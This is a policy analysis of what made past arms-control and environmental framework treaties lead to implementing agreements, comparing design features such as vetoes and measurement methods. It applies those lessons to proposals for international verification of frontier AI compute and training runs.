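Fearon offered a less hopeful explanation for some vague agreements. If governments think nobody could check or enforce any deal, they have no reason to bargain seriously over its terms. They may still sign a vague agreement for political reasons, or a framework agreement to organize further discussion.

Negotiators on the biological weapons protocol had to weigh inspection against secrecy. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman modeled the military version of that problem. Arming is expensive, so rivals could both gain by agreeing to limit it, but what inspectors see can also help their government plan an attack.

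A deal therefore needs enough transparency to catch cheating but not so much that it leaves either side unsafe. If, on a scale from 0 to 10, one state needs transparency of at least 3 to trust the deal and the other can safely allow up to 5, they can agree on any level from 3 to 5. If the first state needs at least 6, no level works, and better drafting or more meetings would not help, even though both states would save money by disarming.

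Coe and Vaynman examined Iraq's weapons programs after the 1991 Gulf War, the arms competition among the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War, which together account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over two centuries. Three cases cannot show how often the problem arises elsewhere, but a solution would have been worth the most in these cases. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev described the same problem when the American envoy Averell Harriman promised that inspectors would not spy. Khrushchev replied that nobody could stop a mouse from going for the cheese.

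The access a state needs to verify an agreement can change, and so can the access it is able to give. Fearon notes that each government could detect the other's tests in the atmosphere without inspectors, which helped to make the 1963 partial test ban possible. Reconnaissance satellites then reduced the access each side had to ask for, which made it possible to negotiate limits on missiles in 1972, while the Soviet Union was still refusing to admit inspectors on the ground. A state can also become able to show more. For instance, a state with missile submarines hidden at sea risks less by letting foreigners count its silos.

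If Coe and Vaynman are right, leaving verification to a later protocol helps only if something makes checking easier or less dangerous in the meantime. Otherwise negotiators will meet the same obstacle when they write the protocol, as they did with biological weapons. However, the model is about military danger, and governments can sometimes protect commercial secrets more easily than military ones.

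### The agreements that no sample contains

All this evidence has a selection problem because the treaties researchers can study are not typical of the promises governments make. Article 43 is famous for its failure and the Montreal Protocol for its success, while the cases in between get less attention.

The five gaps between convention and protocol that Villalobos and Maas list average about 13 years, but every one of them ends with a protocol in force. The average therefore leaves out waits that have not ended. The Council of Europe's 1995 convention on national minorities has no protocol, and the liability protocol to the Basel Convention, adopted in 1999, had still not entered into force 25 years later. The 1979 convention on air pollution in Europe and North America, by contrast, has eight protocols, so a short list of examples can support almost any conclusion about how well starting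 broad and adding detail later works.

Larger samples do not solve this problem. Downs used agreements in force, and Koremenos used agreements that states had concluded. An Article 43 agreement could not appear in either sample, because no government ever signed one. Both samples therefore exclude permanent deferral, the outcome that matters most here.

If Matz-Lück is right that states choose the framework form when they are already at a stalemate, the form will look worse than it is. Suppose that governments solve 80 percent of easy problems and 30 percent of hard ones, whichever kind of treaty they use. They face 100 of each, and use framework conventions for 80 of the hard problems and 20 of the easy ones:

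| | Hard problems solved | Easy problems solved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 framework conventions | 24 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 40 percent |
| 100 detailed treaties | 6 of 20 | 64 of 80 | 70 percent |

Detailed treaties can succeed far more often than broad ones even when the form of the treaty makes no difference, because they may address easier problems. Mitchell therefore argues in *Problem Structure, Institutional Design, and the Relative Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements* that researchers must account for the kind of problem before crediting a treaty's design. The contrast between ozone and climate shows how much the kind of problem can matter.

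The bias can also make weak treaties look good. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, warned that states may keep most of their treaty promises because they promise little beyond what they would have done anyway. Their example was the Mediterranean Plan, which won consensus by dropping any meaningful restriction on dumping waste at sea, so a country could comply fully and continue dumping.

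The effect of a treaty's design is hardest to separate from the effect of political will. A government that wants an agreement to work will press for deadlines, money and inspectors, and will then ratify the result. Strong texts would therefore tend to be implemented even if their wording had no effect. Comparing one agreement before and after a rule change seems to be a better test, though it can have the same problem. Under GATT, a country that lost a trade dispute could block the ruling against it, and countries kept some restrictions that broke the rules. From 1995 the WTO adopted rulings automatically unless every member objected. But governments agreed to that change in the same negotiations that produced much deeper cuts in trade barriers, so the stronger rule coincided with greater political will.

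## Which design features went with implementation

Seven treaty cases are too few to prove much about treaties in general, and they aren't a random sample. They can still show which design features were common among the promises that states carried out and which were just as common among the rest. Three of the cases contain two promises with different results, so the table has ten rows. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) and the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) never promised the protocols that their members later tried to write, so for those two the table measures time from the start of negotiations.

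| Promise | Deadline and default | Model text | Body already at work | Consents needed | Decision rule | Cost of staying out | Agreed measuring method | Outcome and years taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 43 forces, 1945 | "As soon as possible"; no default | None | None | Five permanent members, plus the contributor | Veto | None | None | Permanently deferred, 81 years |
| NPT inspections, 1968 | 18 months from start of talks; no default | Yes, from 1971 | IAEA | One state and the IAEA | Each agreement separate | Loss of nuclear trade | Yes, accounts of material | In force for all but one state; under 4 years for the earliest, almost 9 for West Germany |
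| NPT disarmament, 1968 | "At an early date"; no default | None | None | At least the five nuclear-weapon states | Each state's own consent | None | Only for some weapons | Permanently deferred, 58 years |
| BWC protocol, 1994 | November 2001; no default | 210-page draft | None | All taking part, about 55 | Consensus | None | None | Rejected in 2001; no draft after 32 years |
| Threshold test ban, 1974 | None | Protocol of 1974, replaced in 1990 | None | Two | Both must agree | None | Only after the 1988 experiment | In force after 16 years |
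| Complete test ban, 1996 | None | Full text before signature | Preparatory commission | 44 named states | Each of the 44 can block | None | Yes, monitoring network | Not in force after 30 years |
| Ozone protocol, 1985 | 1987, met; last cut automatic unless two-thirds objected | Competing drafts | UNEP | 11 states with two-thirds of use | Two-thirds vote if consensus fails | Loss of trade in the chemicals | Yes, production + imports − exports | In force in under 4 years |
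| Kyoto Protocol, 1992 | 1997, met; no default | None | Climate secretariat | 55 states, with 55 percent of industrial countries' emissions | Consensus on the text | None | Yes, reported emissions | In force after nearly 13 years |
| Pandemic annex, 2025 | May 2026, missed; nobody can sign the treaty until it is done | Rival drafts | WHO | No single state's | Two-thirds possible, consensus in practice | None | Shares agreed, but not who owes them | Unfinished after 18 months |
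| Autonomous weapons, 2013 | Report due in 2028; no default | Agreed elements | Expert group | All 128 parties | Consensus | None | None | Unfinished after 13 years |

Four of the ten promises have led to an agreement in force, four have not, and negotiators are still working on two. The features below are ordered by how well they separate the successes from the failures.

### Vetoes and measurement

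Of the features in the table, the number of governments that can block an agreement comes closest to separating the frameworks that were implemented from those that were not. Inspections under the NPT required agreement between the IAEA and one state at a time, and the threshold treaty required agreement between two states. None of the agreements in the table that five or more governments could each block has taken effect.

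Agreement becomes less likely as more governments hold a veto. Suppose each government is 95 percent likely to accept a text, whatever the others do. Five governments would then all accept it 77 percent of the time, and 44 would do so about 10 percent of the time. All 128 parties to the CCW would agree about once in 700 attempts. Real governments bargain and copy one another, so these figures exaggerate the problem, but a veto is also worth more to its holder when everyone else has already agreed.

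There are exceptions in both directions. Climate negotiators adopted the Kyoto Protocol by consensus, but it gave developing countries no targets, and the United States could let the text through and never ratify it. No single government can veto the pandemic annex, but the countries that make vaccines and the countries that find pathogens each have something close to a veto as a group.

An agreed way of measuring compliance is the next best guide to whether a framework is implemented. None of the four agreements took effect without one. The threshold treaty is the clearest case, because the same two governments failed to ratify it while they disputed the yields and ratified it after they had tested the measurement methods together. In 1947, by contrast, the officers planning the Article 43 forces had no common measure for comparing Soviet infantry with American aircraft carriers.

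Measurement gives a suspicious government less reason to refuse an agreement and removes a reluctant government's best excuse, but it doesn't make any government want one. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has the best monitoring system in the table and is still not in force.

### Trade, staff, dates and drafts

In only two cases, the NPT's inspections and the ozone protocol, did states face a heavy penalty for staying out, and nearly every state has now joined both. None of the failed commitments carried a comparable penalty. Two cases are very few, though, and such a penalty works only if members control something that outsiders want to buy. Kyoto took effect without one, and the United States stayed out without consequence.

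Having an existing organization helped countries write implementing agreements faster, but it did not guarantee that they would finish. The IAEA had inspectors and procedures before the NPT existed, and its members wrote the model inspection agreement in under a year. WHO is one of the oldest and largest international organizations, yet its members have still not finished the pandemic annex. An organization's staff can draft a compromise and explain how it would work, but governments still have to agree to it.

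Deadlines alone are not enough. Ozone and climate negotiators met several of theirs, but the negotiators on the pandemic annex missed theirs even though the whole treaty depended on it. Four months later, according to Ramakrishnan, country delegations agreed that there was no reason to rush, given the stakes. The threshold treaty had no deadline for its new verification rules but eventually got them.

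The default outcome after a missed deadline matters more than the date, but only if it hurts the governments that are holding out. The ozone protocol's last cut was automatic, so delay helped the governments that wanted the cut, whereas delay on the pandemic annex mostly hurts the poor countries that are waiting for vaccines.

A model text had the weakest link to implementation of the six features. Negotiators had a detailed draft of the biological weapons protocol, a finished comprehensive test ban treaty and 25 agreed articles for the UN's forces, but none of these took effect. Only the NPT's model agreement clearly helped, because states signed one at a time and each could see that others had accepted the same terms. In a joint negotiation, a draft saves time on wording, which is seldom the main obstacle.

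### Intelsat: interim terms that led to permanent ones

This ranking was bound to fit the cases it came from, so two other cases provide a fairer test. The first is Intelsat, the international body that owned and ran the first global system of communications satellites. The United States, several European governments, Canada, Japan and Australia founded it in August 1964 under an interim agreement and left the permanent agreement for later.

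The United States wanted satellites in orbit quickly, as a Cold War success. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), which examines the organization as a precedent for developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), describes a promise of later talks as the concession that got the United States favorable terms quickly. Everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, and the Europeans wanted to renegotiate once it had.

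Each member's share of the votes depended on its share of long-distance telephone traffic. The United States had about 60 percent of the votes at the start and never less than 50.5 percent. On important matters, it also needed 12.5 percentage points from other members. For some of these, such as budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 points after sixty days without a decision. An American company, COMSAT, managed the system.

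The interim agreement, printed in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), also set a timetable for its own replacement. Intelsat's governing committee had to report on the options by 1 January 1969. The United States had to call a conference within three months of the report, and members would aim to have permanent terms in force by 1 January 1970. The agreement already specified that the permanent body would protect members' investments and that every party would have a say in general policy. The interim agreement would remain in force until the new one took effect.

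That default suited the United States, which wanted the interim terms to last as long as possible. The committee nevertheless reported on time, and the conference opened in February 1969. The day before it opened, English (1969) circulated a draft American position in *U.S. Delegation Papers for Committee II*. Under this draft, permanent terms could take effect without every existing member if those left out got a fair financial settlement, so a small member could not expect to hold up the rest.

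The negotiators missed the 1970 target by more than three years. A committee spent 1969 reducing the number of rival proposals, and in early 1970 Japan and Australia offered a compromise that became the basis for a draft. At the last conference, in spring 1971, delegates needed a two-thirds majority to change the parts still in dispute. The United States accepted a 40 percent cap on its votes, and COMSAT was to stop managing the system after a transition.

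To take effect, the permanent agreement needed two-thirds of the members to join, and they had to hold two-thirds of the shares that determined votes. Since the other members together could never hold more than 49.5 percent, the United States had a veto, and no other single member did. The agreement also had to take effect within 18 months of opening for signature on 20 August 1971. According to the dates in the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981), about a dozen governments joined between the start of November 1972 and 14 December, when both thresholds had been met. After the required sixty-day wait, the agreement took effect on 12 February 1973, eight days before the deadline. Missing the deadline would have left the interim terms and the American majority in place, so governments that wanted more influence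 had a good reason to hurry.

### The Six-Party Talks: verification left until last

North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003, and that August it began talks with China, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. The joint statement of the Six-Party Talks (2005) set the goal of "verifiable denuclearization" of the Korean peninsula. North Korea committed to abandoning its nuclear weapons and existing nuclear programs and to returning to IAEA safeguards "at an early date", a phrase also used in the NPT's disarmament article. The other five offered North Korea energy aid, and the United States affirmed that it had no intention of attacking it.

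The only date the parties set was for another meeting in early November, and they did not settle who would inspect North Korea or what inspectors could do. Arms Control Wonk (2005), a specialist blog, observed that month that the statement was meant to defer the details. North Korea tested a nuclear device a year later.

Under two further agreements in 2007, North Korea would disable its main plutonium facilities at Yongbyon and declare its nuclear activities in return for political benefits and a million tons of heavy fuel oil or the equivalent. But Arms Control Today's *Six-Party Talks Stall Over Sampling* notes that the agreements did not require a verification protocol, so North Korea could insist that verification belonged to a later phase.

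North Korea delivered its declaration in June 2008. In July the six parties agreed on an outline of site visits, document reviews and interviews, plus any other measures they all accepted. The United States then proposed a much broader draft, reproduced in the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Global Fissile Material Report 2009* (2009). It would have given experts "full access upon request" to any site, declared or not, and let them take samples out of the country. North Korea called the access terms "coercive", according to Arms Control Today.

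Washington refused to remove North Korea from its list of state sponsors of terrorism until the two sides agreed on a protocol. North Korea replied that its declaration had already earned the removal, and it stopped disabling Yongbyon on 14 August, as Crail recounts in *Verification Dispute Stalls NK Nuclear Talks*.

American negotiators reached a compromise in Pyongyang in October 2008. According to the US State Department's *U.S.-North Korea Understandings on Verification* (2008), experts could visit declared sites, visit other sites by mutual consent, and take samples. Both sides knew from the 1992 plutonium dispute what samples might reveal. The United States then removed North Korea from its list of state sponsors of terrorism. But American officials described the promise on sampling as verbal, and North Korea insisted that only the written terms counted.

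In December 2008 China tried to avoid the problem by using the phrase "scientific verification procedures". North Korea was the only party to reject the Chinese text. Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice said that about 80 percent of the protocol was agreed, but the missing part would have tested the declaration. Washington wanted to stop the fuel shipments in response, but it had already delivered its own 200,000 tons, and China and Russia continued with theirs.

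The following April, the UN Security Council condemned a North Korean rocket launch. North Korea quit the talks and expelled the monitors from Yongbyon, according to Arms Control Today's *N. Korea Launches Rocket, Renounces Talks*.

Sigal (2018), in *For North Korea, Verifying Requires Reconciling*, puts more of the blame on Washington. In his account, North Korea was fairly willing to accept verification when the United States moved away from hostility, and balked when Washington did not follow through. The August halt fits that account, but the December refusal fits it less well because the United States had by then removed North Korea from the terrorism list. Either way, the earlier agreements had rewarded North Korea for disablement and left verification undefined, so each government could plausibly accuse the other of breaking the deal.

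| Feature | Intelsat | Six-Party Talks |
|---|---|---|
| Governments able to block | One, the United States | All six |
| Agreed measuring method | Yes, each member's traffic | None; talks failed over sampling |
| Cost of staying out | Loss of vote and ownership, with compensation | Little; China and Russia continued fuel deliveries |
| Body already at work | Interim committee and COMSAT | IAEA, in a supporting role |
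| Deadline and default | 1970, missed; text would lapse after 18 months and interim terms continue | None for verification |
| Model text | Principles only | American draft, 2008 |
| Outcome | In force after eight and a half years | No protocol; talks ended after three and a half years |

The ranking passes both tests, but they were easy because someone who had read neither text could have guessed the results. Intelsat's members were mostly allies dividing up a profitable business. In the Six-Party Talks, enemies asked North Korea to give up bombs it had already built.

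Unlike the seven cases, Intelsat shows an interim arrangement leading to a permanent one. Peacekeeping, by contrast, made it easier to forget Article 43. One difference is that Intelsat's interim agreement named a convener and a date. Another is that the governments unhappy with the interim terms had some bargaining power, because a global system needed ground stations in their territory. Most of the governments that wanted Article 43 forces had nothing the five permanent members needed.

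### What drafters choose and what they cannot

Drafters can choose the voting rule, the number of ratifications required, the deadline and what happens if it is missed, and who calls the next meeting, but not whether the parties are rivals, how much compliance will cost, or whether a substitute for the banned product is nearly ready.

Negotiators can only partly choose some design features. Scientists can improve a measuring method, as they did with the 1988 test explosions, but no treaty wording would make a fermenter used for weapons look different from one used for vaccines. A trade penalty is possible only where members sell something that outsiders need.

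These conditions also shape the drafters' choices, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. Mitchell compares the Montreal Protocol with the convention on trade in endangered species. Few facilities made ozone-destroying chemicals, while millions of people could smuggle animals or plants. That difference made the ozone rules easier to enforce and also influenced which enforcement rules governments wrote. Mitchell doubts that the problem dictates every clause, which would mean the clauses themselves explain nothing, and thinks negotiators have "real, but constrained, alternatives". To separate the two effects, Mitchell proposes comparing treaties that deal with similar problems, such as the agreements on tuna fishing on the high seas.

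A crude check on the table suggests that the given conditions explain most of the results. Eight promises have a result so far, and a simple rule is right about six of them. The rule predicts success only where a promise asked little of the most powerful governments or offered them a clear gain. It correctly predicts success for the NPT's inspections and the ozone protocol, and failure for the UN's forces, disarmament, the biological protocol and the complete test ban. It is wrong about Kyoto and gives no clear answer on the threshold treaty. It is also easier to judge how much a promise asked of governments after seeing how they responded, so six out of eight probably overstates the rule's accuracy.

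Design explains more when the agreements being compared address the same problem. In May 1996, states negotiating under the CCW's consensus rule agreed only to tighter restrictions on anti-personnel mines. Nineteen months later, 122 states signed a complete ban negotiated elsewhere under a two-thirds rule. The comprehensive nuclear test ban treaty would already be in force if it had required ratification by any 65 states. More states have the IAEA's compulsory safeguards agreement than its optional protocol.

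Treaty design has mostly determined whether willing governments get an agreement and how soon. It has rarely brought in a powerful government that didn't want one. The United States, Russia and China stayed out of the mine ban, and an easier entry-into-force rule for the nuclear test ban treaty would not have bound the United States or China to stop testing. The ozone protocol came closest by bringing in China and India, but that took a trade ban, extra time to comply and a fund.

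## What the record predicts for an AI verification or compute-monitoring body

The AI proposals with the most government support have the fewest of the features associated with implementation in the past. The table scores six proposals on those features. The last proposal comes from *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by the independent scientists on the UN's Scientific Advisory Board. Under it, developers would notify their government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the company supplying the chips would check that they had before giving them access.

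| Proposal | Deadline | Model text | Body already at work | Consents needed | Decision rule | Cost of staying out | Agreed measuring method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-China incident channel | None for its rules | None published | None | Two | Both must agree | None | None; "incident" undefined |
| Institution in the September call | None | None | UN panel and dialogue, neither able to inspect | Undecided; in practice the United States and China | Undecided | None | None; capability thresholds unset |
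| Singapore's UN framework convention | None | None | None | Undecided | Undecided | None | None |
| Paris declaration's evaluation framework | None | None | National AI institutes | No particular state's | Each signatory acts for itself | None | Still to be written |
| MIRI's draft agreement | Limits apply from the start | Complete draft | None | The United States and China | Secretariat updates thresholds | Possible loss of advanced chips | Operations, checked by monitoring chips |
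| UN advisers' reporting system | None | Outline only | Cloud companies' own records | Possibly one state at a time | Each state's own law | Loss of large-scale computing | Chip-hours |

The institution in the September call and Singapore's convention most resemble Article 43 of the UN Charter, although Article 43 was at least a promise. Governments have endorsed a purpose without specifying the size, powers or funding of the body that would serve it, and the strongest states can block that body by not taking part.

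The reporting system most resembles the NPT's safeguards agreements. States could join separately, those that stayed out would lose access to something they want, and the measuring is mostly bookkeeping. The survey *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a similar proposal by the researcher Haydn Belfield for a "Secure Chips Agreement" modeled on the NPT. No government has taken up the reporting system or Belfield's proposal.

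MIRI's draft, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), is more like the complete nuclear test ban, because its rules are ready but the states it depends on have not accepted them. The incident channel looks like the threshold test treaty of 1974, since it involves two governments, covers a narrow subject and has no agreed way of measuring. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), it was still unclear from public statements two days before the Shenzhen summit who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The summit settled little more. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) quotes Trump telling NBC that both leaders wanted "at least minimum guardrails" and that "we didn't get into the definition".

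The channel would not verify anything, but it probably has the best chance of getting working rules among the proposals that governments back, because only two states have to agree on the rules.

### Counting chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) divides verification into three tasks: finding the chips, checking what they are doing, and testing the finished model. Finding the chips is by far the easiest.

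Inspectors could start monitoring compute immediately if they had permission to enter declared data centers. They would count the chips and install cameras to make sure none were removed, much as the IAEA does with nuclear fuel. Ansari rates such inspections as ready to use now.

Servers could also estimate a chip's location by timing its replies to coded messages. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives 10 milliseconds after the server sends its message must have come from a chip no more than 1,500 kilometers away (300,000 kilometers a second for 5 milliseconds each way). Several servers in different places can narrow the area further. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. The chips would need better protection against tampering before a rival government could rely on the results.

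Neither method finds undeclared chips. Scher and Thiergart would therefore track chips from the factory onward, as nuclear accountants track uranium, instead of searching the world for secret data centers. This works well for chips not yet made. For the millions already sold, somebody would first have to draw up an inventory that governments believe.

### Checking a training run

Nuclear inspectors can weigh fuel, but counting chips does not reveal what the chips are computing. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at Oxford, points out that an inspector in the same room as a computer can learn almost nothing about its calculations without special tools.

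The most developed answer is to account for a data center's chip-hours. Suppose a data center runs 10,000 chips for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours. The operator declares training and other jobs that account for 7 million of them, leaving 200,000 unexplained. Inspectors pick small pieces of the declared jobs at random and re-run them in a data center that both sides trust, to see whether the results match. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the speed of Nvidia's H100, the unexplained chip-hours could hide at most 7.2 × 10²³ operations. This is under MIRI's limit of 10²⁴, so the operator passes. Two such months would exceed the limit, so inspectors would have to carry unexplained chip-hours forward from one month to the next.

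Each step depends on equipment or trust that doesn't exist yet. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper mostly by researchers at the think tank RAND, list six separate ways, or layers, of checking large-scale AI work:

- security features built into the chips, which record what they do
- devices that read the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things like power use
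- programs for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- ordinary intelligence work

The three layers that rely on people are the closest to ready, but nobody knows how well they would work against a government that chose its staff for loyalty. The three technical layers still need research, and Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around them until that research makes real progress. The layers cover only work that uses thousands of chips for months, so smaller projects would avoid both the burden and the scrutiny.

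Estimates of how long the research would take vary widely. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), the main Oxford Martin study, estimates that states could not verify rules on data-center computation today but could after about five years of serious effort. Ansari reports an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop chips that meter their own operations, and another four years before enough of the world's chips have the feature. An agreement signed now that relied on such chips could not be fully checked until between 2032 and 2034. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test a secure processor that attaches to existing chips in under two years. Estimates from experts consulted by the UN Scientific Advisory Board ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

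The board is nevertheless more optimistic than the Oxford group about what states can check today, including the amount of computing power and how developers divide it between training and use. They disagree less than they appear to, because they assume different conditions. The board has in mind audits with some access and trust, whereas Harack and colleagues deliberately assumed hard conditions, with rapidly improving methods and AI used in intelligence agencies and armies. For an agreement between the United States and China, the harder assumptions seem right.

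Small trials have begun. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, an article by the hardware firm Amodo, describes a pilot that re-runs computations on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. A startup called Lucid Computing runs a test bed where a government-funded team attacks the equipment, controls the test plan and publishes failures as well as successes. Amodo sells this kind of engineering, so the published failures will be the more useful evidence.

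### Judging what a model can do

When an AI model is tested, the inspector must know that it is the model the developer uses, and the developer must know that the inspector is not copying it. Confidential computing helps with both. The chip runs only code that both sides have approved, keeps the developer's model and the inspector's test questions hidden from the other side, and releases only the score. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, presents such methods as a way for the United States and China to check each other without giving up secrets. Recent Nvidia chips can do this on a limited scale, though the UN board doubts that the protection would hold against every government.

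If it did hold, it would ease the conflict between inspection and secrecy that the biological weapons negotiators never resolved.

The other difficulty is interpreting the score. Researchers cannot yet determine a model's abilities by examining its inner workings, and Scher and Thiergart describe the science of testing as still in its early stages. Baker and colleagues add that even a perfectly verified score does not show whether the rule behind it reduces the danger. Inspectors may well be able to confirm that a model scored 40 percent on an agreed test long before there is agreement on whether that score is safe.

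The thresholds governments promised in the Seoul statement and the September call depend on the judgment that scientists are least able to make. A limit on computation is cruder, but two hostile governments might at least agree on whether someone had broken it.

Rules on military AI are even harder to verify. Harack and colleagues rate the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as very limited today and still limited after five years of work, which is a bad sign for the Shenzhen understanding on human involvement and for the talks in Geneva.

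### Few suppliers

Two differences between AI and the earlier cases matter most, one making oversight easier and the other making it harder. The first is that very few companies make advanced chips. According to the UN board, TSMC of Taiwan makes about 90 percent of the most advanced ones. Ansari counts fewer than two dozen factories worldwide that could make reasonably advanced chips in 2023. That is comparable to the few dozen companies that made CFCs, and far fewer than the countless laboratories that could grow a dangerous germ. A handful of governments could therefore require inspections as a condition of supplying chips, as nuclear exporters did with reactors.

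The United States already restricts chip sales to China to protect the American lead. Bessent said, according to AsiaOne, that Nvidia's second-tier H200 was still the best chip China could buy, under license. A threat to withhold chips is unlikely to sway a country that expects them to be withheld anyway. To give China a reason to join, Washington would have to offer chips in return for inspections.

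The offer also loses value over time. Bessent noted that Chinese buyers were ordering few H200s while China developed its own chips, though he thought China was probably many years behind. Ansari warns that a few firms may dominate chipmaking for about as long as it takes to do the research needed to build verification into the chips.

### What sixteen years would do to a threshold

Compute thresholds are harder to rely on than nuclear test limits because they go out of date. The 150-kiloton limit in the Threshold Test Ban Treaty meant the same when the treaty took effect in 1990 as when it was signed in 1974, but developers keep finding ways to get more capability from each computing operation.

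Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI measured this in 2024. They estimated that the computation needed to train a language model to a fixed level of performance had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Suppose governments agree on the European Union's figure of 10²⁵ operations, and the models they are worried about need exactly that much on the day of signing. After a delay of t months, the computation needed for the same model is

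10²⁵ ÷ 2^(t/8)

| Delay before the rule takes effect | Needed, if it halves every 8 months | Needed, if it halves every 14 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
| 5 years | 5.5 × 10²² | 5.1 × 10²³ |
| 16 years | 6.0 × 10¹⁷ | 7.4 × 10²⁰ |

Sixteen years is 24 halvings, which divides the requirement by nearly 17 million. One H100 chip at full speed could do the remaining computation in ten minutes, or in about nine days if the requirement halved at the slower rate. Neither trend can be expected to continue undisturbed until 2042, and the estimate stops in 2023, since which time AI companies have begun to automate some of their own research. But after only five years, the same model would take between a 20th and a 180th of the computation, and a fixed threshold would miss it.

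A fixed threshold can also come to cover too many developers. The UN board notes that the computation used to train leading models has doubled about every six months for a decade. If that continued for five years, the largest runs would be about a thousand times bigger, and a limit that had caught only the two or three biggest developers would catch many ordinary ones. Ansari cites one recommendation to raise the European threshold to 10²⁶ for a similar reason. Regulators would therefore have reason to raise the threshold to reduce their workload and reason to lower it to catch dangerous models, and they would need a procedure for choosing.

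### Four objections

Some people think seeking an implementing agreement is a mistake. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want the US-China talks to stay a modest exchange of technical practices between experts and senior officials, with no negotiated deal. Their proposal avoids promising anything it won't deliver. A framework can be useful without a protocol. The nuclear test ban's monitoring network works even though the treaty is not in force, but it has staff, a budget and instruments. A framework that provides only for meetings has much less to sustain it, as the gap after the 2024 Geneva talks showed.

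A crisis might break this pattern. Baker and colleagues point to the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 as shocks that produced fairly quick cooperation, even between rivals. The hotline came eight months after the Cuban crisis and the partial test ban ten months after it, but the ban covered only tests that each side could already detect from a distance. The Korean War did not produce Article 43 agreements, the biological protocol failed despite the anthrax letters, and COVID-19 led to a Pandemic Agreement that no government can yet sign. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 led mainly to the September call, which has no deadline. Shocks seem to speed up whatever is nearly finished, which is a reason to prepare a tested method and a draft before a crisis rather than wait for one.

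AI may also make checking cheaper. Scher and Thiergart imagine an AI system, trusted by both sides, that could examine a rival's code and models and report only whether they complied. This could remove much of the expense of inspection and some of the secrecy problem. But each government would want proof that the other had not tampered with the system, and better AI would help people attack verification equipment as well as build it. Governments would also still have to allow the checks, a problem that Trump's offer of an AI verification system for biological weapons has already run into.

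The hardest objection to answer is that AI moves too fast for treaties about bombs and refrigerants to predict anything. The record covers only ten promises, and none of them dealt with anything that changed as quickly as AI. But the features that best separated success from failure were the number of governments able to block and an agreed way to measure. It is hard to see why faster technology would make a veto easier to overcome. If anything, a government that believes it is ahead in a fast race has more to gain by holding out. Speed could also frighten governments into acting, and the old cases can't rule that out. The think tank IFP recounts that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. Whether fear or rivalry prevails will depend on politics, and the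 record is little help in predicting it.

### Five designs and their costs

The cheapest useful step is probably a joint verification experiment like the one in 1988. Each government would choose a data center on its own territory and train a model built for the experiment, which would contain no secrets. Engineers from both countries would use their own instruments to estimate the number of operations in the training run, then compare their estimates with the true figure. The experiment could use H200 chips, which China can already buy under license and which Amodo is using in its pilot. IFP has recommended that Washington use its dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures. Shih and colleagues, who include Chinese and Western researchers, discuss how to research verification in a way both countries could trust. They group the methods into oversight, mathematical or technical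 proof, and infrastructure, and find that some are more mature than others.

The money needed would be trivial compared with what either country spends on AI. The harder parts are letting a rival's engineers near working equipment and risking an embarrassing result, as the Americans did in 1988. Officials who dislike the idea could also keep asking for one more experiment.

An interim technical body could then do the routine work of keeping a register of declared chips, agreeing on how to count operations, and running the incident channel. National AI institutes could lend the staff. But governments might find this body adequate and stop there, as they did with peacekeeping, so the interim agreement should name a convener and a date for the permanent talks, as Intelsat's did. A stricter version would make the interim terms expire, but a missed deadline would then leave nothing in place, as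 with New START. Setting a date for talks without an expiry seems better, since even a mediocre chip register would be more useful than none.

Thresholds need a faster procedure than ratification, and the ozone treaty has one. Under a similar procedure, parties to an AI agreement could change a threshold by a two-thirds vote that binds everyone, perhaps with a formula that lowers it every year unless a majority objects. Ansari notes that the EU's law allows updates but has no automatic formula. A government's companies could then be bound by a number it voted against, which is very close to what Kratsios meant by "drift". Giving the United States and China a veto over the vote would reassure them but bring back some of the problems of Article 43, though two vetoes would be less of an obstacle than five. A formula could also be wrong, and would then forbid harmless work or permit dangerous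 work until someone corrected it.

Drafting a model agreement first would take almost no resources, and states could then sign one at a time, as they did with the IAEA's. A model agreement would suit the UN board's reporting system, since the duties (notify, check, report) are the same everywhere. But in most of the earlier cases a draft did little by itself, and one written before the experiments might commit everyone to a method that doesn't work. The drafters would also have to decide whether American and Chinese laboratories must accept the same terms as everyone else. Exempting them, as the NPT exempted the nuclear-weapon states, would make an agreement easier to conclude but would leave out most of the leading developers.

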